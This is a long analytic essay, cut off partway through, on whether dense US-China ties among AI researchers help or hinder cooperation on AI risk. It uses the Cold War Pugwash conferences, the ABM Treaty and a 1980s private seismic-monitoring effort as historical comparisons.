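# Pugwash-era scientist networks and the ties between American and Chinese AI researchers

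## Two kinds of scientific contact, and two predictions

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists had few places to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. The best known was the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists from ten countries met in a Nova Scotia fishing village. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how a small committee chose the participants and invited them as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The discussions were private, and a published statement of findings followed. Other groups worked in a similar way, including the Dartmouth Conferences and a Soviet–American study group that grew out of Pugwash. All of these efforts were small, and the tenth Pugwash conference, held in London in 1962, had 175 delegates.

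American and Chinese researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) meet quite differently. They write papers together, attend the same conferences, and often work in the same American laboratories. They usually collaborate because they share a method, a dataset or an employer, and most of their contact has nothing to do with danger.

People who worry about AI nevertheless often cite Pugwash as a model. A 2023 commentary in Project Syndicate called on scientists, technologists and philosophers from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI, and offered Pugwash as a precedent to build on. Americans and Chinese have far more contact with each other than Americans and Soviets ever did, but it is disputed whether more contact makes cooperation on AI risk easier. There is a serious argument that it makes cooperation harder, because governments come to see the researchers themselves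 as a security problem.

### Working ties and policy channels

In 1995 the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen defined transnational relations, in a passage that Kraft and colleagues quote, as regular interactions across borders in which at least one party does not act for a government. This definition is too broad to distinguish the two kinds of scientific contact, because it covers both a Pugwash meeting and a joint paper on image recognition.

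A *working tie* is a link for producing research, such as a joint paper, a job or a shared conference. A *policy channel* is a link for discussing danger and restraint, such as a Pugwash meeting or a dialogue on AI safety. Many policy channels are "track two" talks, in which experts meet unofficially and can report to their governments but do not negotiate for them.

If we ignore this distinction and compare Pugwash with coauthorship, we vary both the number of ties and their purpose, since Pugwash was a sparse network for discussing restraint and coauthorship is a dense one for producing papers. If Pugwash helped bring about a treaty and coauthorship never does, we could not tell which difference was responsible. A fairer comparison puts Pugwash next to today's AI safety dialogues, and today's joint papers next to whatever research Soviet and American scientists managed to do together.

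That leaves open whether working ties contribute to policy channels, and there is some reason to think they do. Pugwash organizers scheduled their meetings just before or after big scientific conferences in the same city, to save on travel. An opinion article, Scientific American's *We Need Scientific Brainstorming about Shared Global Dangers*, argues more broadly that research cooperation gives scientists opportunities to think together about shared problems, including the misuse of AI. Its author discussed arms reductions with Soviet physicists in the 1980s, and notes that two of them had spent decades in fusion research with foreign colleagues. The same two people can easily have both kinds of link, so the terms classify links rather than people.

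"Density" also needs defining. It can mean the number of ties, their share of all research, or their number compared with what we would expect if researchers chose partners without regard to nationality. These measures can move in opposite directions. The number of joint papers can rise every year while their share of all papers falls, because the papers each country publishes on its own increase faster.

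### The optimistic prediction

People believed that scientific contact makes peace easier before anyone had a theory of how it does so. Niels Bohr urged the United Nations in 1950 to remove obstacles to the free exchange of information. Participants at the third Pugwash conference declared in 1958 that understanding among scientists of different countries was "an excellent instrument for bridging the gap between nations". Neither text explains how understanding between scientists would affect what their governments decide.

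The political scientist Peter Haas proposed a mechanism. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and policy coordination, starts from the ignorance of decision-makers. Ministers cannot work out their country's interest in a problem such as the thinning of the ozone layer if they do not understand what causes it. Raw data will not help them much, and neither will guesses about what other states intend. They need an account of how the process works and what would follow from each course of action. Haas calls the kind of group that can supply one an *epistemic community*: a network of professionals with recognized expertise whose members share

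1. values that give them a reason to act,
2. beliefs about cause and effect in their field,
3. standards for deciding what counts as valid knowledge, and
4. a common policy enterprise, that is, a set of practices directed at a problem in the conviction that human welfare will improve as a result.

The optimistic prediction for two rival countries begins with their scientists meeting repeatedly through conferences, journals and joint research, which Haas names as routes by which a community's ideas spread across borders. The scientists pick up a common technical language and find out who on the other side is competent and honest. Some of them come to agree on how a danger arises and what would reduce it. Then a crisis, or a scientific result that reaches the news, makes leaders notice how little they understand. Leaders in both countries ask their experts for advice, the experts give compatible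 answers because they share causal beliefs, and the two countries' policies converge. Where the experts also gain posts in ministries and international bodies, the cooperation may outlast the balance of power that first allowed it.

The emphasis on trust comes from advocates of scientific exchange, but Haas's definition of an epistemic community doesn't include trust. It requires shared beliefs and a shared project, and two researchers can like each other a good deal without having either.

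Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) gives contact a smaller role. It traces nuclear arms control to a community of American experts who worked out the ideas at home. The American government adopted those ideas as its basis for negotiation, and they spread to the Soviet Union and became part of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. On this account, contact spreads an idea that already exists, so a few well-placed people might be enough to carry it. Adler also describes the American community as several factions with common ground against shared rivals, so complete agreement is apparently not necessary. If the same holds for AI, the number of American and Chinese researchers who know each other matters less than whether either country has a worked-out idea of restraint for them to carry.

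The weakest step is the one from working ties to an epistemic community. Haas points out that members of a profession or discipline may share causal approaches and a body of agreed knowledge, but they lack the shared normative commitments of an epistemic community. Keynesians might be an epistemic community, for example, but economists as a whole are a profession. By that test, the AI researchers who publish together across the Pacific are a discipline, and more joint papers would not change that. Even Pugwash is a doubtful fit. Kraft and colleagues think it was closer to an international non-governmental organization, whose members shared professional training and a set of values.

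Haas adds other limits on experts' influence. The distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow their experts. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps, politics tends to decide the outcome. Leaders sometimes consult specialists to justify a choice they have already made, or to postpone one.

The theory also has less research behind it than its fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that the idea has hardly developed since 1992 and that most studies cover only groups of scientists and single cases. A single case in which experts agreed and a treaty followed cannot show how often experts agreed and no treaty followed.

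### The pessimistic prediction

Joint research is meant to move knowledge across a border. A job moves even more, because employees learn a great deal that is never published. When two states see that knowledge as a source of military or economic strength, every tie is also a way for it to reach the rival. The Scientific American article argues for openness but grants that the West has secrets to protect. The dispute is over how much knowledge leaks and what is worth giving up to stop it.

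A denser network is more likely to produce at least one leak, even if each tie is no riskier. Suppose, for illustration, that one tie in a thousand leaks something a government wanted to keep to itself, and that the ties are independent of each other. With *n* ties and a leak probability *p* for each, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 2 percent for 20 ties and above 99 percent for 5,000. A government that looks at the rate of leaks per tie would treat the two networks alike, but one that reacts to individual cases would almost certainly have a case to react to in the larger network.

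Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, explains how a case becomes a reason for exceptional measures. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they kept the traditional view that security concerns survival, but asked how an issue comes to count as a matter of survival. The process begins when someone presents the issue as an existential threat to something people value, such as the state or the economy, and insists that it needs an immediate and extraordinary response. If an audience accepts the claim, the issue is no longer handled through ordinary politics. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* stresses that the claim is a "speech act" like a bet or a promise, in that the speaker does something by uttering it.

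In science, securitization turns paperwork such as a visa form or a professor's second appointment into a matter of *research security*, the government and university rules meant to keep research from reaching a rival state. Both real and exaggerated leaks can be securitized, so the term does not imply that the threat is imaginary.

Under the theory, a persuasive official could securitize scientific contact even where there are few ties or none, so the theory does not imply that dense ties cause securitization. The link to density is an extra hypothesis, based on the idea that more ties give officials more incidents to cite and more people whose ordinary work fits the accusation. It has some historical support. Kraft and colleagues note that international conferences, research collaborations and, for some, a past in exile made nuclear scientists especially plausible targets for allegations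 of subversion.

Ties can also give one government leverage over another. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, observe that large networks tend to grow lopsided. Newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, so a few "hubs" end up handling most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it, which they call the *panopticon effect*, and can deny others the use of it, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes the idea as an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

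The state needs both jurisdiction and domestic institutions that let it act. In Farrell and Newman's examples, the United States and its allies can both watch and block international bank messaging. The United States can also watch the internet, but it has no domestic institutions for demanding that other states lose access.

They were arguing against the more hopeful school of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected networks to develop many hubs and become less lopsided over time. Nye also argued that "entanglement" restrains states, since an attack on a partner's systems may damage one's own. This is a second reason for optimism, because a government that depends on joint research has something to lose by ending it, even if the researchers' advice doesn't persuade it.

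Farrell and Newman wrote about finance and the internet, so their argument carries over to science only if research also has hubs under one state's authority. In AI research, plausible hubs include the large conferences and the American universities and laboratories that train and hire people from around the world. But two groups who write a paper together by email rely on very little that a government could shut down. Farrell and Newman also exempt markets that have many suppliers and don't need shared infrastructure. Leverage therefore depends more on how concentrated a network is than on how dense it is, and a dense network with evenly spread ties would give neither side much leverage. Where hubs do exist, the state without them also has a reason to pull back, by keeping its people at home or building its own hubs, so the pessimistic prediction applies to China as much as to the United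 States.

Policy channels have also drawn suspicion. The historian John Krige has claimed that intelligence gathering played a part in the scientific exchanges around President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, and some critics have portrayed arms-control scientists as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. But a policy channel involves few people, whom a government can identify in advance, and they discuss how to limit a technology, not how to build it. So if the pessimists are right, working ties should suffer first.

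### Rarity as a third possibility

Matthew Evangelista, whose book *Unarmed Forces* is the seminal study of Soviet scientists in Pugwash, raised a different possibility in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), his slides for a physicists' conference in Trieste. He asked which lessons of the Soviet–American experience might apply to China and the United States. One difference he listed was that non-governmental contacts were rare between Soviets and Americans but are much more extensive between Chinese and Americans, so contacts between arms-control scientists are "not so 'special'".

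The slide gives no reason why rarity should matter. One possible reason is that a leader with almost no other source of information on the rival's thinking will listen closely to a physicist just back from a meeting with the other side. Another is that a person with such access is easier to notice among a few dozen than among many thousands. In either case, a policy channel loses value as other contact grows, even without hostility. Leaders who already hear about the other country from executives, investors and returning students may not need the scientists.

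This is one bullet point in a lecture about nuclear weapons, so it should carry little weight. Evangelista also listed other actual or possible differences between the two cases. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and in relative decline from the 1970s, while China's is strong and growing. Rough nuclear parity favored restraint then and may be missing now. Soviet scientists had privileged access to their leaders. He left open whether Chinese scientists do, and whether leaders in Beijing could carry out their advice against opposition from the rest of the security establishment. He also asked whether disputes over trade, the South China Sea or Xinjiang would block cooperation. Any of these could make an American–Chinese channel weak for reasons unrelated to rarity.

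### What each prediction would look like in practice

| Prediction | In working ties | In policy channels | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Researchers who collaborate go on to start or join talks about danger | Experts on both sides give matching advice and officials act on it | Years of dense ties with no common policy aim, or with advice that officials ignore |
| Pessimistic | Restrictions follow growth in ties and fall hardest where ties are densest or most concentrated | Governments watch or restrict participants, though less than they do researchers | Restrictions where ties are few, or long growth in ties without them |
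| Rarity | Little direct effect | Talks carry weight while other contact is scarce and lose it as other contact spreads | Talks that win leaders' attention within an already dense relationship |

Timing helps a great deal in telling these apart. Haas recommends comparing policymakers in one country over time, and comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where none was. A treaty that followed a conference is weak evidence for the optimistic prediction on its own. Stronger evidence would show that the experts held the idea before it appeared in government, and would include some sign that officials got it from them.

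The pessimistic prediction is harder to test, because China's rise as a scientific power would produce more joint research and more American alarm even if neither affected the other. Ties and restrictions growing together is therefore weak evidence for the prediction. It would be more informative to know whether officials justify restrictions by citing particular collaborations and people or China's strength in general. It would also help to know whether restrictions reach fields that matter just as much to the military but have few ties with China.

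Both predictions can also come true at once. A government could take an idea about restraint from a dozen experts in a private meeting and, in the same month, tighten the rules on thousands of researchers who have never discussed restraint. A failed AI dialogue might fit either the pessimistic prediction or Evangelista's point about rarity, depending on whether officials stopped the participants from meeting or let them meet and ignored the result.

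## Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1957–1972

On 9 July 1955, Bertrand Russell read out the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London. It was a response to the hydrogen bomb, and most of its eleven signatories, including Albert Einstein, were Nobel laureates. The manifesto called for an end to the arms race and nuclear tests, and asked scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Only one signatory, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Eastern bloc (Kraft and Sachse 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*).

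Russell had tried to get a Soviet signature. In April he sent a draft to the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who answered in June that he was interested but wanted a meeting to edit the text. Using the records of the Soviet Pugwash Committee, Lüscher (2020) found that the leadership of the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved this reply. Russell published the text without holding the meeting or getting a Soviet signature.

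The conference took two more years to arrange. Its organizers planned to hold it in India in January 1957, but dropped the plan after the Suez crisis. They then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, to pay for the meeting and host it at his estate in Pugwash, Nova Scotia.

Pugwash had no formal members. Its Continuing Committee often invited people on a colleague's recommendation, and someone invited one year might not be invited the next. From 1961 the conferences included working groups on particular problems. Participants were supposed to quietly pass on what they learned, through political contacts at home. About 430 scientists had attended at least one conference by 1967, and there were thirty national groups by 1971.

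Paul Rubinson (2020) writes in *American Scientists in "Communist Conclaves"* that the American Pugwash group was constantly short of money and that fundraising was one of the main duties of its chairman, the physicist Bernard Feld. Many scientists also had doubts about the project. When Joseph Rotblat, the British-based physicist who served as secretary-general, sent a questionnaire to scientists in Western countries in the late 1950s, only 20 percent replied. A follow-up survey in Britain found 48 percent in favor of Pugwash, 27 percent against and 25 percent indifferent. Of 66 members of the US National Academy of Sciences who answered a separate survey, 13 opposed the meetings because they distrusted Soviet intentions or doubted that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament.

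### Few other ways to meet

The American and Soviet governments limited ordinary scientific contact through quotas. Their first exchange agreement, of January 1958, provided for twenty graduate students in each direction in the first academic year and thirty in the second. The two countries' academies of sciences made their own agreement in 1959, also with quotas, which covered a few dozen visits a year. Working ties were therefore limited too, so Pugwash doesn't show how a policy channel performs when the two countries also have thousands of joint research projects.

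Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study that tests Matthew Evangelista's account of Pugwash step by step, concludes that Soviet and American scientists had little or no chance to discuss security policy outside Pugwash in 1957. They also had no personal networks to rely on. A Soviet physicist could read American critics' articles on nuclear strategy, but in them the critics argued from American interests. In person, an American could explain why a policy might benefit the Soviet Union, and could try again at the next meeting if the first attempt failed.

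This gives some support to the idea that a policy channel owes part of its value to rarity.

### Soviet control of the delegates

Pugwash invited people as individuals, but the Soviet Union sent delegations. The Central Committee approved four people for the first conference. Three were scientists from the Academy of Sciences, led by the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, a vice president of the Academy and a Party member since 1932. The fourth was Vladimir Pavlichenko, officially Topchiev's translator and aide. According to Lüscher, he also monitored the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service. Pavlichenko attended again in 1958 and co-wrote several Soviet books about Pugwash. His presence and KGB role are reasonably well established, but it is unclear how far he constrained the others, because little evidence survives of the informal talks at the meetings.

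The delegates also had written orders. The orders for the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Canada in the spring of 1958, ran to twelve pages. The scientists were to link the launch of Sputnik to the danger of nuclear war and insist that peaceful uses of atomic energy posed no threat to health. Under later directives, delegates were to condemn American and British operations in the Middle East and reject Western objections that nobody could yet reliably verify a test ban.

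The Party also used Pugwash for its own purposes at home. Weeks after the first conference, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko suggested that the growing movement of scientists could strengthen the Soviet campaign for disarmament. The Central Committee ordered a press campaign and a large conference in Moscow, and about a month later more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered there.

Andrei Sakharov, the weapons physicist who became a dissident, later complained in letters to Pugwash that its Soviet delegates acted as functionaries. The directives suggest he was partly right, but they show only what Moscow wanted delegates to say. Topchiev's correspondence shows that he had some room to act on his own judgment.

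In 1959 the Hungarian-born American physicist Leo Szilard sent Nikita Khrushchev a paper defending a "balance of terror", in which each side's ability to destroy the other's cities would keep the peace. This contradicted the official Soviet policy of complete disarmament. Topchiev forwarded the paper and told the Central Committee that Szilard was in effect calling for "the legalization of nuclear weapons". He advised against publishing it in the Soviet press, explaining that the editors would have to attack it and that this would damage relations with a valuable contact.

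The same double role makes the Soviet reports hard to use as evidence. The official statement of the 1960 conference in Moscow called the discussions cordial and constructive, but the Soviet delegation's internal report described accusations and arguments from the beginning. Pugwash had reason to appear harmonious, and the delegates had reason to show their superiors that they had defended the Party line, so neither document is a neutral record.

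### American suspicion

Eaton became an embarrassment to the scientists he had helped. He was openly friendly toward Khrushchev and earned the nickname "red capitalist". In September 1960 he told the press that the next conference would take place in Moscow because the State Department refused to let Chinese physicists attend a meeting in the United States. Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* treats this as the final provocation, and three leading American participants, Harrison Brown, Bentley Glass and Eugene Rabinowitch, wrote a letter breaking with him. Historians have usually seen Eaton as naive. Zaidi argues in *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* that this is unfair, and that Eaton was genuinely committed to peace and was competing with the scientists for influence over the conferences.

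The suspicion continued after the break with Eaton. In 1960, Senator Thomas Dodd issued a report that called the conferences "communist conclaves" and the American participants dupes. A report that reached the House intelligence committee in 1980 again described Soviet delegates as using Pugwash for propaganda.

Dodd's report did little harm at first. The Kennedy administration included people sympathetic to arms control, and Pugwash scientists helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests except underground. But Rubinson reports that such accusations encouraged President Johnson to cut the group's ties with the government. Members of the American group meanwhile worried more about the opposite charge, that they were puppets of the CIA.

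In the early 1960s the State Department also tried to limit the channel directly by barring advisers to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*.

All this happened when contact was scarce, which fits poorly with the prediction that suspicion grows with the number of ties. Anti-communism seems to have been enough to make a few dozen scientists look dangerous. A larger network might still have provoked much harsher measures, but there was no larger Soviet–American network to compare.

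### The argument against missile defense

An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, is meant to destroy an incoming nuclear missile before it reaches its target. American scientists came to believe that such defenses on both sides would make nuclear war more likely, for two reasons.

1. They would speed up the arms race, because the simplest and cheapest answer to a defense is to build enough warheads to overwhelm it.
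2. They would make crises more dangerous, because a defense works best against the weakened forces of a country that has already suffered an attack.

A hypothetical example shows how the two reasons are connected. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and a surprise attack would destroy 80 percent of the victim's missiles. The victim could still fire the remaining 200, which should be enough to deter the attack. If the attacker has a defense that can stop 150 warheads, however, only 50 get through, and the defense has removed three-quarters of the retaliation. Against a full first strike of 1,000 warheads, the same defense would stop only 15 percent. The defense therefore protects a country much more if that country strikes first.

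To still land 200 warheads against a defense that can stop 150, the threatened country needs 350 missiles to survive an attack. If a fifth survive, it must own 1,750, so the defense gives it a reason to build 750 more.

The argument against missile defenses assumes that the purpose of nuclear weapons is deterrence. In the early 1960s the Soviet military still planned to strike first if it saw an American attack coming, and official Soviet policy called for complete disarmament. Someone who held either view had little reason to protect each side's ability to retaliate. Szilard's 1959 paper had run into the same difficulty, and the Americans who later argued against missile defenses had to persuade Soviet colleagues to accept deterrence as well as the case against defenses.

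### From American scientists to Soviet leaders

American experts developed the idea at home rather than in a Pugwash discussion, as Emanuel Adler's history of arms control also holds. They then worked hard to convince the Soviet delegates.

Large conferences were a poor place for this, so a smaller forum mattered a good deal. At Lac Beauport in 1958, Szilard suggested private talks on disarmament among ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists. Topchiev took the proposal to Khrushchev in June, with the support of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic program, and the minister responsible for it. The Party leadership agreed within weeks, but no meeting took place that year. Szilard tried again in 1960, and the American delegates stayed on after the Moscow Pugwash conference for an informal bilateral meeting. This became the first session of the Soviet-American Disarmament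 Study group, usually known as SADS.

The best evidence that such talks changed anyone's mind concerns the head of the Soviet delegation, a post the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov took over in 1964. In January of that year, the delegation's leader was deeply skeptical of the American argument. By the end of the year, after more informal meetings with American scientists, he had become more sympathetic. Two Americans who met him before and after the change credited those meetings. Rani considers this strong evidence that the dialogue changed participants' views, and infers that other Soviet scientists probably changed theirs too.

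The inference is plausible but rests on very few people. Both witnesses were Americans and had some reason to think well of American arguments. The head of a delegation also had more private meetings than most of its members, so he isn't a typical case. Still, some people on the Soviet side did come to advocate limits. Lev Artsimovich, the physicist who led Soviet research on nuclear fusion, was one of the most senior scientists to take up the argument.

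By 1967 outsiders could see the disagreement. At a Pugwash conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defenses and a Soviet military official argued against it. Political leaders in Moscow learned of the dispute. That December, Soviet government officials attended a SADS meeting.

Party leader Leonid Brezhnev, Prime Minister Aleksei Kosygin, and the members of a commission on arms control made the decisions that mattered. Scientists who attended Pugwash had personal and institutional links to these few people, but there is very little direct evidence that they argued against missile defense to them. The secrecy of Soviet policymaking could explain the gap, and Kraft and colleagues observe that many of the records historians of Pugwash would need remain classified. The lack of evidence is therefore only weak evidence that such conversations never happened,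 though it doesn't suggest that they did.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, part of the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It barred each country from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each could keep two defense sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, but a 1974 agreement reduced this to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

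### Did the scientists cause the treaty?

Evangelista's account has four steps. American scientists became worried about missile defenses, they convinced influential Soviet scientists, those scientists told their leaders, and the leaders agreed to limits because of what they had heard. Few people dispute the first step, and the second has good support. The evidence for the last two is largely circumstantial. The scientists had access and prestige, and Soviet leaders came to understand the strategic argument while the scientists were promoting it.

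Millionshchikov made a bolder claim in September 1972, four months after the treaty, in a memorandum he drafted for the leadership of the Soviet Academy. It reviewed fifteen years of Pugwash and listed international agreements for which he thought Pugwash deserved credit. Evangelista and colleagues call the document particularly valuable, but note that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support. That gave him a reason to make the list long. The memorandum is better evidence of what he expected his superiors to value, and perhaps to believe, than of what caused the treaty.

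Several other explanations are available, and some of them are strong.

Soviet leaders could also hear the argument against missile defense from the American government. In June 1967, President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, presented it to Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it because he saw nothing wrong with a weapon that protected people. Soviet delegates had first argued about missile defense with their American colleagues more than three years earlier, so by the time of the summit the scientists had either not reached the prime minister or not convinced him. The Soviet position changed between Glassboro and the end of the decade, when both channels were active, so the timing isn't evidence for one over the other. Rani thinks statements by American officials, before and during SALT, likely contributed to the change.

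The Soviet government may have signed the treaty because it doubted that missile defenses would work. Its own projects had gone badly, and by 1972 it was fairly pessimistic about the near future of the technology. If its leaders already believed that an effective system was out of reach, they had almost nothing to lose by giving it up, and they would have signed whether or not they thought defenses were destabilizing. This seems to me the most serious rival to Evangelista's account. It still involves scientists, however, because the doubts had to come from people with technical knowledge, some of whom may have attended Pugwash.

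Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted a success in arms control for its own sake, which helps to explain why they negotiated. This motive does not explain why they would give up a weapon they still believed in, so it is most convincing when combined with doubts about the technology.

By about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. This parity removed an obstacle to an agreement, because a country that is behind will resist a freeze that makes its inferiority permanent. But parity would have made many different agreements easier, including one that limited only offensive weapons, so it cannot explain on its own why the two sides limited defenses so strictly.

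Defending the whole Soviet Union against missiles would have been enormously expensive. But the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing rapidly after 1972, which suggests that the government was not desperate to save money on nuclear weapons. Cost probably mattered mainly because Soviet leaders doubted that the system would work.

Rani sees two possibilities and considers them about equally likely. Either the leaders' technical advisers were all pessimistic, in which case the treaty would have happened without the strategic argument, or some were still optimistic, in which case the scientists' warnings were crucial. Even if those odds are right, they cover only the final step. For Pugwash to have been decisive, the leaders must also have absorbed the argument from their own scientists, who must have learned it through Pugwash and the meetings that grew out of it. If, for illustration, each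 of those conditions had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that Pugwash was decisive would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about one in three.

One reader of the case study objected that Rani treats the two explanations as equally likely but still calls the treaty a big win for unofficial diplomacy. In reply to another reader, Rani made the narrower claim that the discussions were necessary for the Soviet side to propose extensive limits and to be enthusiastic about them. They were not strictly necessary for the treaty, since Soviet negotiators might have accepted an American proposal during bargaining, although Rani thinks this unlikely.

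A one-in-three chance of having been decisive would still be remarkable for a few dozen people with hardly any money, but it has to be weighed against what the treaty achieved. Rani doubts that the treaty did much to slow the arms race directly, because neither country was close to building a defense against a full attack. Its larger benefit was political, in that it made later negotiations easier and showed that the two governments could at least discuss nuclear strategy in the same terms. Soviet negotiators may, however, have used American arguments to signal that they were ready to deal, without believing them. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996) calls the scientists icebreakers, which seems about right, since an icebreaker opens a route that others may or may not take.

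### Was state control a defect?

The Soviet government controlled its Pugwash delegation, so Western participants could never be sure whether they were hearing a colleague's opinion or a directive. The directives made some arguments almost predictable. At the third conference, in Austria in 1958, Topchiev read a telegram of welcome from Khrushchev, and some Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviet delegates merely repeated their government's position. Topchiev reported that his delegation had persuaded them it showed Soviet scientists' influence on the government instead.

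His answer was self-serving, but he had a point. The Party chose people it trusted, and those people could get a proposal to Khrushchev in a few weeks. Because the leadership wanted to use Pugwash, it also read the reports. Evangelista even suggests that a KGB officer among the participants could have carried news of the discussions directly to the leadership. A Soviet scientist independent enough to ignore the Party line would have been a more candid partner for the Americans, but would probably have had less influence in Moscow.

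The American experience supports the same conclusion. American participants spoke more freely, and they lost much of their access under Johnson. This loss mattered less because the idea had come from the United States and already had supporters in Washington. If the Soviet scientists had been the ones with a new idea, the American participants might have had too little access to pass it on to their government.

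Only some of this control seems to have helped, however. Choosing delegates whom the leadership trusted gave the channel its access, but telling them what to say made it harder for them to learn anything or report it honestly. The missile-defense argument passed through Pugwash mostly after 1964, when Millionshchikov's group had more freedom to set its own agenda but had kept its connections, which fits this reading. In the heavily scripted meetings of the late 1950s, discussions of the test ban had led to what Rotblat remembered as "very heated" exchanges, with each side accusing the other.

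## American seismometers at the Soviet test site, 1985–1988

The 1963 test-ban treaty left underground nuclear tests legal, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree how to verify a complete ban. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors, and the United States wanted more.

In the summer of 1958, American, British and Soviet government scientists met in Geneva and agreed on a system of monitoring stations inside their countries. When diplomats took over that autumn, the American delegation presented new evidence that more stations might be necessary. The Soviet side found it hard to believe that science alone had changed the American position, as William Sweet recounts in a sidebar to Frank von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989). Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, later helped to arrange a second attempt at monitoring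 without the American government.

### Earthquake or bomb?

Ringdal (1987) calls underground tests by far the hardest to verify. Waves from an underground explosion travel through the earth the way earthquake waves do. Instruments on another continent easily pick up a large test, but a small one can be lost in background noise or mistaken for a minor earthquake or a mining blast.

Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes partly by frequency, because explosions produce relatively more high-frequency waves. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) gives an example from September 1979, when a seismic array in Norway showed a distant earthquake between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz and a Soviet nuclear test between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. The test's yield was half a kiloton, equivalent to 500 tons of TNT. High frequencies fade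 quickly with distance, so a station near the test site has a great advantage.

Opponents of a ban also worried about cheating. A country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern, and some opponents claimed that this would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300. Experiments found a much smaller effect. *Sovetsko-amerikanskii proekt po monitoringu podzemnykh iadernykh ispytanii*, a Russian history of the seismic project (Amramina and Pilipenko 2018), gives a factor of about 60 for an American experiment in 1966 and about 30 for a Soviet one in 1976. If signal strength is roughly proportional to the size of the explosion, a muffled 3-kiloton test would look like 10 tons at a factor of 300, but like 100 tons at a factor of 30.

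A separate dispute concerned large tests. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Some American seismologists replied that the rock under Kazakhstan absorbs less energy than the rock under Nevada. If the same bomb produces twice the signal in Kazakhstan, an analyst relying on Nevada data could mistake a legal 100-kiloton test for an illegal 200-kiloton one. Soviet censors cut articles about this dispute out of Western journals, including articles that defended the Soviet Union.

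Stations inside the Soviet Union could measure the rock and the background noise directly. According to a grant summary on Grantome, earlier recordings from the region came from Iran, Afghanistan and India, and the waves had crossed geologically active zones on the way. Better data could not settle how much risk was acceptable, however, and *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, an article from the Livermore weapons laboratory, leaves that question to political and military judgment.

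### Finding someone who could say yes

Evgenii Velikhov was a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who had come to arms control through Pugwash and its bilateral study group. In the spring of 1983, after President Reagan announced his plan for a space-based missile defense, Velikhov founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. In an open letter, its members asked American scientists whether they still opposed missile defenses. The Federation of American Scientists, which von Hippel chaired, answered that it still opposed them, and its leaders flew to Moscow that November.

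Von Hippel (2013) recalls that Velikhov's American visitors learned only later that he belonged to Mikhail Gorbachev's brain trust. Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and on 6 August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda and said that nobody could verify it.

That October, on a bus in Copenhagen, Velikhov told von Hippel that a private foreign group might be able to monitor the main Soviet test site. Thomas Cochran independently developed a similar plan. He was a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that often sued the government. While trying to count secret American tests, he thought of putting private seismometers around the Nevada site. He expected that nobody would pay for a project that seemed to favor Moscow, and a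 colleague suggested monitoring both countries.

In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), von Hippel wonders whether a Soviet colleague had passed Cochran's idea to Velikhov. The dates make this unlikely, since Cochran says in Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026) that he drafted his proposal in January 1986 and presented it to Soviet scientists at a later meeting in Virginia. At least two other Americans were working on similar plans, so several people apparently had the idea at about the same time. The contacts mattered because they led to someone who could get permission.

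Cochran had tried the official route and failed. He drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev and showed them to Vitaly Churkin, a young Soviet diplomat, over lunch in Washington. Churkin insisted that the letters also call on the United States to join the moratorium, which defeated the purpose of a neutral proposal. The Soviet foreign ministry also found the plan unacceptable.

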